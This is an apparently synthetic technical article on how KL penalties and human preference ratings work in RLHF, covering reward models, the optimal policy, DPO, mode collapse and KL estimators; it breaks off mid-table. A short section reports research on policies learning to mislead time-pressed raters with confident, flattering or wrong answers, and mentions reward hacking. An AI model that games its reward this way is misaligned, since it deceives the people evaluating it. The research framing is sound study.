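# KL penalties and human preference ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback

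## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. A model with only that training tends to continue a text even when the user wants an answer. For example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany. RLHF is one of the steps that turn such a model into an assistant. It suits qualities such as tact, which are easy to recognise but hard to specify, because most people can read two responses and say which they prefer. RLHF uses many of these choices to create a score that a computer can calculate for any response,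 then trains the model to produce responses that score well.

### One post through the pipeline

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. For example, one post is from a nervous 20-year-old man who wants tips for his first ever date the next day. He and the woman will cycle half an hour to the beach, but it is too cool to swim. The post is the prompt, and the model must summarise it in fewer than 48 tokens.

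Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write the kind of response they want, and the model trains on these examples as it trained on web text, by predicting the next token. For summarization, Reddit supplied examples for free, since many users add a short summary to their own posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes hiring about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge responses, and using about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. The resulting model imitates the examples fairly well, and researchers usually keep a frozen copy of it as the reference policy, from which they measure later drift. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model being trained, seen as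 a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

The next step is to sample responses and compare them. For the beach post, the fine-tuned model produced a summary about a date with a girl the poster met a few days ago and a question about what to bring and do. The poster's own summary mentions a first date after three years in a relationship and describes him as terrified. Suppose a rater, a person who judges model responses, reads the post and picks the better summary. The choice is not obvious, because the model's summary leaves out that this is his first date, while "terrified" is stronger than anything in the post. The rater's choice is a preference rating. Tens of thousands of these ratings make up the training data for the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number.

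The reinforcement learning stage comes next, and it doesn't involve the human raters. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to make the tokens of better-than-expected responses more probable. Each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train their reward model and 31,000 prompts without human labels for this last stage. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from the version just before it. Separately, the KL penalty discourages drift from the reference policy by reducing the score, with a coefficient β setting the penalty's strength. After this training, the summary of the beach post mentions the first ever date, the cycling and the nerves, and ends with "Thanks!", as the post does.

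Researchers can repeat the process, with raters comparing responses from the newly trained policy. For InstructGPT, however, most comparisons came from the supervised models, so the reward model scored responses from a policy that its training data barely covered.

### From choices to scores

To get from choices to numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference:

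$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

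$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5, it predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 0.73. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a correction about 2.7 times as strong. When three raters choose A and one chooses B, the loss is smallest at a predicted probability of 0.75 for A, which means A's score is ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than B's.

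The difference between two responses' scores is the log odds that a rater will prefer one to the other. It is easy to mistake for a measure of how much better that response is, but it is large for a trivial improvement that every rater notices and prefers, and close to zero for a serious improvement that almost no rater notices.

The absolute level of the score carries no information either, because adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore identify only reward differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers fix the level by convention; Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Comparisons also spare raters from having to give consistent absolute ratings, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes. In early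 experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent ratings when asked for fine-grained numbers.

Collecting several comparisons each time a rater reads a prompt saves money. Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four responses, and used a loss that extends the formula above to four options. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together in training prevented the overfitting.

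The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Because the model has already been trained on text, it only has to learn from the comparisons what raters prefer.

### Measuring drift

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, given a prompt $x$, it is

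$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the responses $y$ that the policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable $y$ is under the policy than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5, and training raises the probability of "yes" to 0.9. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. It would be zero for an unchanged policy and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for a policy that always answered "yes". The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them in this example gives 0.51 nats. In the order that RLHF uses, the divergence rises fairly little when the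 policy stops giving a response that the reference policy often gives, but it rises a lot when the policy often gives a response that the reference policy almost never gives. Always giving a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million produces a divergence of 13.8 nats.

Over a longer response, the nats add up token by token. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token, which is roughly the divergence in the yes-or-no example. At 8 nats, the policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 3,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference policy.

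### What a high score can mean

Much confusion about RLHF comes from treating a high score, a rater's approval and a good response as the same thing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the reward used in training, the ratings of people short of time, and an "oracle" reward for what the developers truly want. The oracle reward comes from experts without a time limit or from a correctness check. Experts can be wrong too, so it helps to separate the oracle's verdict from what the developers want, which makes four things in all. The paper's programming experiment has a version of each. In it, a model writes a program, which is judged partly with unit tests that run the program on a given input and check the output.

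| | In the programming experiment |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward: the score that training maximises | Whether the program passes the two simplest unit tests |
| What raters say | A student's verdict within ten minutes, typically after two or three simple tests |
| What raters would say with time and expertise | The result of a full set of tests, 34 on average, that people wrote without a time limit |
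| Whether the response is in fact correct or useful | Whether the program works on every input the problem allows |

(The proxy here is a hand-made imitation of the raters, because Wen and colleagues lacked enough ratings to train a reward model for this task.)

A gap between the proxy reward and raters' stated preferences is a modelling error, in which the reward model predicts a choice that the raters would not make. The reward model may have been trained on too few comparisons, or the response may be unlike any in its training data, which becomes more likely as the policy drifts further from the reference policy. Developers can address the error technically by collecting more preference ratings, especially on the current policy's responses, or by keeping the policy near the reference policy, whose responses the raters have already judged.

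The remaining gaps are judgement errors, in which the reward model correctly predicts the rater's preference but the rater is wrong. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that overloaded people take shortcuts, overlook subtle mistakes and approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long. More time and help from a specialist would remove some of these errors, but not all. InstructGPT's raters had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended, which rereading a short prompt would not resolve.

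A preference rating doesn't show whether the rater made an error, or which one. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which two models responded to a question about who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second response, perhaps because the name was right, or perhaps because the answer was longer or sounded careful. The reward model receives the same training example whatever the reason. Lambert (2025) also points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the responses may be wrong.

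The KL penalty depends only on the probability distributions of the policy and the reference model, so it has no term for whether a response is true or good for the user. It limits modelling error by keeping the policy where the reward model still predicts raters well. But if the reward model were perfect and raters reliably preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the policy would learn confidence, and the penalty would be the same as for an equal drift towards something good. A larger β would slow both harmful and beneficial changes. Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less accurate once it is a target, applies to the raters' approval as well as to the reward model's prediction of it.

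The distinction between judgement error and modelling error also matters when reading experiments. In one experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a sentiment classifier replaced the human raters, and the simulated rater always chose the text that the classifier scored higher. The classifier's score was the gold reward, the quantity an experiment treats as the truth, so judgement error was zero by construction. Such experiments are cheap and precise, but their results apply only to modelling error.

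### Origins, and what remains in use

KL control, the practice of maximising a reward while staying close to a prior policy, comes from control theory. Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence models in *Sequence Tutor* (2016), with a trained next-token model as the prior and rewards based on music theory. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), they applied it to chatbots, with rewards based on cues such as the sentiment people expressed in conversation, and warned that trivially exploiting such rewards can make performance worse. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had trained game-playing agents on people's choices between clips of behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues combined KL control with learning from human comparisons on GPT-2, a pretrained language model. Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on summaries and supervised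 their raters much more closely. InstructGPT extended the method to the prompts OpenAI's customers wrote, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT used the same methods with slight differences in data collection.

Developers still use every part of that pipeline in 2026, but within a longer one. Liu and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning the standard framework. Lambert describes RLHF as now one component among several. Developers also train on verifiable rewards, which come from a check, such as comparing an output with the known answer to a maths problem, and need no model of preference. The last stage of training DeepSeek's R1 mixed these rewards with preference reward models. In some recent recipes, developers train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. Direct preference optimisation, popular since late 2023, fits the policy to the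 comparisons without a separate reward model.

Published examples of the older parts are easy to find. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) trains a reward model on 1,130 human preference examples about plans for recovering from harm on a computer. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises drift from the starting policy with β = 0.04 and uses a judge model to supply the reward. These are research projects, and the leading companies disclose much less. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. When an AI judge replaces human raters, the policy is exposed to the judge's errors instead of the raters' errors.

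## What the KL penalty does to the trained model

When the score includes the KL penalty, a one-line formula gives the exact end point of training, the best possible policy, for any reward and any β. Much of the case for and against the penalty follows from this formula.

### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

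The first term is the average proxy reward over the policy's responses. The second is the drift in nats multiplied by β, so β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of drift. At β = 0.5, one nat of drift improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than half a point.

To find the best policy, write both terms as one sum over responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

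Then take out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm, using the fact that $r/\beta = \ln e^{r/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is nearly a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives a proper probability distribution:

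$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, and training with the penalty amounts to moving the policy towards it.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising a response's reward by one point multiplies its odds against any other response by 1.6 at β = 2, by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.5. Under $\pi^*$, the reward minus the penalty, $r - \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the same for every response, so moving probability from one response to another can't improve the objective.

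### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is common and useless, B is fairly common and good, and C is rare and harmful. Their reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, so it is right about A and B but badly overrates C.

At β = 1, the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^3 = 20.1$. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.700, 0.788 and 0.201, which add up to Z = 1.689. Dividing by Z gives the new probabilities: 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. The expected proxy reward is 0.467 + 3 × 0.119 = 0.82, and the expected true value is 0.467 − 0.119 = 0.35. The KL divergence is the expected reward divided by β, minus ln Z, or 0.82 − 0.52 = 0.30 nats. The same steps give the other rows:

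| | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | −0.28 | 2.21 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true value peaks at about 0.37, near β = 1.3, where the policy has moved a lot of probability from A to B and not much to C. Below β = 0.59, C is more probable than B and the true value is negative. With no penalty at all, the best policy always gives C, at a divergence of 4.6 nats and a true value of −1. (The numbers are invented, and only experiments can show where a real reward model's peak lies.)

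The penalty limited C's probability only because C was rare under the reference policy, and it would have done the same to a rare but excellent response. It therefore protects against reward-model errors only when they affect responses that are rare under that policy, and the formula does not guarantee that they will.

### What the penalty was for

The designers of RLHF gave three reasons for the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues wanted an entropy bonus, to encourage the policy to explore and discourage it from collapsing onto a single mode, or cluster of similar responses. They also wanted the policy's outputs to resemble those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues gave the same two reasons and added a third. In their style experiments, raters judged only whether a continuation was, for example, positive in tone, so the researchers made the penalty part of the task definition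 and relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy drift further from the original model, it earned more reward but its text was less natural.

An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows how one term can do several of these jobs:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

H is entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads and is zero for a policy that always gives the same response. An entropy bonus alone would favour spreading probability over every possible string of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. The other term penalises gibberish because it is lower when the policy's responses are improbable under the reference policy. In the three-response example, it subtracts β × 4.6 per unit of probability on C and only β × 0.36 per unit on A.

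### The Bayesian reading

Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward, which is highest only when all the probability is on the top-scoring response, or on several that tie. In the example, each hundredth of probability that moves from B to C adds 0.02 to the expected reward, however much has already moved, so the expected reward keeps rising until C has all the probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward model would prevent it. Even if one story were the best, users would not want it in reply to every request for a story. Real training runs stop before full collapse, but Korbak and colleagues cite studies in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied in translation, summarisation, dialogue and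 code.

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that the penalty turns reward maximisation into the problem of updating a belief on evidence. The reference policy is the prior, a distribution over responses before anyone considers which are desirable. The reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy π\* is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

The three responses show that π\* can be computed as a Bayesian posterior. Subtracting 3 from every reward leaves π\* unchanged and makes the rewards −3, −2 and 0. At β = 1, $e^r$ can then be read as the probability that a response counts as "optimal", which is 0.05 for A, 0.14 for B and 1 for C. Multiplying by the priors of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rescaling gives posteriors of 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12, as in the table. On this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. Halving β squares each of those probabilities, which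 has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice.

For a real language model, nobody can compute the posterior because Z is a sum over every possible response. Statisticians often handle this problem with variational inference, in which they choose a family of manageable distributions and search it for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Maximising J is variational inference where the family is the set of distributions the network can represent.

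This view separates the target from the method of reaching it, which has been useful in practice. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) wanted the benefits of reinforcement learning for commercial models whose weights they couldn't access. They kept the model fixed as the prior and sampled from the posterior directly. To do this, they ran several attempts at a task in parallel, used a small trained network to estimate how well each was likely to turn out, and repeatedly dropped weak attempts and copied strong ones. The method beat prompting on simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks. With enough computation per task, it also beat group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that requires access to the weights.

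But the Bayesian reading doesn't show that the evidence is reliable. In the β = 0.5 row of the table, the policy is exactly the Bayesian posterior, yet its true value is negative. In ordinary statistics, a likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose, whereas here it is a reward score put through an exponential, with no account of how raters or reward models go wrong. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and discuss its faults separately. The exponential also isn't the only option. For a ban on swearing, they suggest giving zero probability to every response that contains a swear word and keeping the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. They also acknowledge that their reading offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

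Their boldest and weakest conclusion is that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence fails, while minimising a divergence works even in forms that aren't reinforcement learning. But the two descriptions of J are mathematically equal, which gives no reason to prefer either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reports that some developers have since dropped the penalty when training on verifiable rewards because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

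### The same penalty without reinforcement learning

Z is also what stops developers from simply using the formula for π\*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to make it cancel. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts by taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

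The Bradley–Terry model predicts a rater's choice from the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it disappears from the difference. What remains can go straight into the usual reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of π\*:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

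In the example, with β = 1, B's probability rises from 0.29 to 0.467, a log ratio of 0.48, and A's falls from 0.70 to 0.414, a log ratio of −0.52. The log ratios differ by 1, as do the rewards, which confirms the algebra. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, and developers can train it on a fixed set of preference ratings much as they would in supervised fine-tuning, without generating new responses during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO-based RLHF and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

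In this loss, β and the reference policy have the same effect as before, although no term is labelled as a penalty. The same ratings move the policy further from the reference when β is smaller. Suppose raters prefer B to A 73% of the time, which is a log odds of about 1. The loss is smallest when the policy's odds of B against A are $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference policy's odds. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

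The two methods have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and there are enough ratings to estimate the true preference rates accurately. With limited data, their optima can differ. If every rating of a pair favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities widens, whatever the value of β. The loss also depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset, while PPO applies the penalty to the responses the policy currently generates.

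### Reverse KL and lost variety

The penalty takes the policy as the first argument of the KL divergence and the reference policy as the second, which is called reverse KL. Swapping them gives forward KL. Textbooks often call reverse KL mode-seeking, because a distribution fitted with it can settle on one cluster and ignore the rest, and forward KL mass-covering, because it heavily penalises leaving anything out.

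Reverse KL penalises narrowing only lightly. If the trained model drops responses that hold 90% of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions, the reverse KL is only 2.3 nats, whereas the forward KL is infinite. This matters because trained models do lose variety. According to Dymetman's summary of the evidence, models trained with verifiable rewards become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, and they sometimes do worse on the second measure than the model they started from.

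GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the cause is the objective itself. In their view, the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" mislead, because they describe what happens when the fitted distribution is too simple to match its target. A large network is flexible, so the question is whether π\* is varied to begin with. They compare two responses under π\*, which makes Z cancel again:

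$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two responses are equally probable under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the higher-reward response becomes $e^{100}$ (more than 10⁴³) times as probable as the other. The difference in reward may be noise in the reward model. If the rewards are equal, as for two correct answers to a maths problem, the responses keep the ratio they had under the reference policy at every β, so a correct but unusual solution stays unusual relative to the common one.

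Switching the penalty to forward KL can make harmful responses more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three responses at β = 1, the harmful response C then has a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.12 under the usual reverse KL penalty. Reverse KL heavily penalizes promoting rare responses, which is useful when the reward model scores them incorrectly.

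Their remedy changes the reward instead. They give every response above a quality threshold a new reward that exactly offsets its rarity under the reference policy, so that these responses all become equally probable under π\*. In their experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, this raised both variety and quality. But the method relies on the reward being right. With a threshold of 1 in the three-response example, B and C would each get a probability of 0.35 at β = 1, and the expected true value would drop from 0.35 to zero.

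In the formula, a larger β brings π\* closer to the reference policy, with all its variety, although the paper's title could suggest that the penalty causes the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward term and describes the penalty as only opposing it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies the loss of variety with β set to zero, where the penalty can't be responsible. GX-Chen and colleagues establish that a weak penalty with unequal rewards specifies a narrow target, so even a perfectly trained model would be narrow.

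Their account works less well for pass-or-fail rewards, where π\* makes every correct answer more probable but keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure if one answer dominates, because they want all good answers to be probable. Dymetman, who does not cite them, treats as ideal the limit of π\* as β approaches zero, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers filtered out. Either way, a policy that matched π\* would be at least as likely as the reference policy to solve a problem in any given number of attempts, so a trained model that does worse than the reference on this measure has not matched π\*.

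Dymetman's explanation is that the network can't represent the target, and that concentrating on a few correct answers is the easiest way to score well. He demonstrates this on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't check the match directly. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. Six of the nine correct sequences had almost no probability, though they hold about half of it in the ideal target. Even a policy able to represent the target collapsed at small β when training began from the reference policy. The example is tiny, and Dymetman presents the general claim as a qualitative prediction.

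Evidence from a larger model supports this. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write computer-checked proofs. They kept the same target, the reference policy with its wrong answers removed, and varied which divergence between policy and target they minimized. The model was most reliable in a single attempt when the divergence was close to reverse KL. When it was close to forward KL, the model proved more theorems given 256 attempts than with any other method they compared. The choice of divergence should have made little difference if the network had been flexible enough to match the target.

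Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, add a cause that would operate even without these limits. Each training step uses a random sample of responses, so it moves the policy partly at random. Suppose a policy splits its answers 50–50 between two solutions, and chance moves it to 60–40 or 40–60. The average is still 50–50, but the policy is less varied either way, and the next step samples from the new policy. Huang and colleagues prove, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, that such noise lowers entropy on average. This holds even when every response receives a reward of −1, where one would expect entropy to rise because common responses are punished most. Their experimental results were consistent with the proof. They propose penalizing drift only among the correct responses, which would preserve variety without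 resisting the move from wrong answers to right ones.

Simpler fixes have had mixed results. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL. *SAGE* (2026) counters that removing the penalty, weakening it or switching to forward KL can improve results when the model gets many attempts, but often makes training unstable and leads to reward hacking or worse results on a single attempt.

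Reverse KL may help a model keep its older skills, which is a separate matter from keeping its responses varied on one task. Lambert describes work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning made a model forget much less than supervised fine-tuning did, with similar or better gains on the new task. The proposed reason is that reverse KL lets a policy shift one cluster of responses towards the new task and leave the others alone, whereas forward KL pulls probability away from old behaviour to cover the new. Lambert also reports an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) in which drift from the starting model, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted how much the model forgot on other tasks, with an R² of 0.96.

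## How the penalty is computed and its strength chosen

The formula for the optimal policy assumes an exact KL divergence, which nobody can compute for a real language model. Training code estimates it from the policy's latest responses, and some popular estimation methods penalise something other than the intended drift.

### One training step

The policy samples a response to a prompt, one token at a time. The training code then runs the finished response through both the policy and the frozen reference policy, and records the log-probability that each assigns to every token. A token's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. The reward for each token is −β times its log-ratio, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score for the whole response.

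Suppose the policy replies "Bring a warm jumper", the reward model scores the reply 1.2, and β is 0.1:

| Token | Probability under the policy | Probability under the reference policy | Log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| warm | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.11 |
| jumper | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.69 | +0.07 |
| (end of reply) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.2 − 0.04 = 1.16 |

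The whole reply is 4.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy, so the log-ratios add up to ln 4.5, or about 1.5. The penalty lowers the score by 0.15, to 1.05. "Jumper" adds a small bonus because the policy has become less likely than the reference policy to choose it.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token in this way when training InstructGPT. They didn't discount later rewards, so every reward after "Bring", including the final score, counts in full toward that token's total. PPO compares the total with a prediction from another network, the value function, and makes the token more probable if the total is higher.

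### Estimating the divergence

The KL divergence is the average of the summed log-ratio over every response the policy could give. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible 24-token continuations, the length Ziegler and colleagues studied, which is too many to average over directly. The 1.5 nats in the example is an estimate from a single sample. Such estimates are right on average but noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that they can even be negative, although a KL divergence never is.

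In a blog post that developers still rely on, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators. Write $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a response sampled from the policy. Then

$$k_1 = -\ln w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \ln w$$

The plain log-ratio is $k_1$. Squaring it makes $k_2$ positive for every sample but introduces some bias. The third estimator, $k_3$, adds $w - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages zero because multiplying $w$ by the policy's probability gives the reference policy's probability, and those probabilities sum to one. $k_3$ is therefore unbiased, and it is never negative because $\ln w$ never exceeds $w - 1$.

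The earlier yes-or-no example, where training raises "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, shows all three at work. The true divergence is 0.37 nats:

| | Value if the policy says "yes" | Value if it says "no" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| $k_3$ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of bell curves. When the curves nearly coincided, with a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.4 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. At a divergence of 0.5, it was 2 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.7 times for $k_3$, while $k_2$ was 25% too high on average. Schulman concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better, but in the yes-or-no example it is as noisy as $k_1$, and its variance can be infinite when the policy almost never gives responses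 that the reference policy gives fairly often.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of the divergence is useful for a progress chart, but training needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights. For any estimator $k$, the gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,k\, \nabla \ln \pi(y)\,] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,\nabla k\,]$$

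The first part exists because changing the weights changes which responses the policy gives, and the second because it changes the value of $k$ on each response. PPO-based RLHF traditionally puts the penalty in the reward, as in the worked step above, so the software treats $k$ as a fixed number and computes only the first part. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, instead adds $k$ to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The software then differentiates $k$ directly but can't differentiate through sampling, so it computes only the second part.

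*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient that each choice produces. With $k_1$, the second part is the average of $\nabla \ln \pi$, which is always zero because probabilities sum to one. Putting $k_1$ in the reward therefore gives exactly the right gradient. Putting it in the loss gives a gradient that doesn't depend on the reference policy and averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating $k_2$ gives $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla \ln \pi$, so $k_2$ in the loss matches $k_1$ in the reward, even though $k_2$ is the only biased estimator of the three. The $k_3$ that GRPO puts in the loss gives $(1 - w)\,\nabla \ln \pi$, which approximates the right gradient only while the two policies are close.

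The errors are largest where the penalty matters most. In the table below, the penalty lowers a token's probability when the multiplier is positive and raises it when the multiplier is negative. The last column gives the results of training runs from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

| | Multiplier when the policy makes a token 100 times more probable | Multiplier when it makes a token 100 times less probable | Training runs |
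|---|---|---|---|
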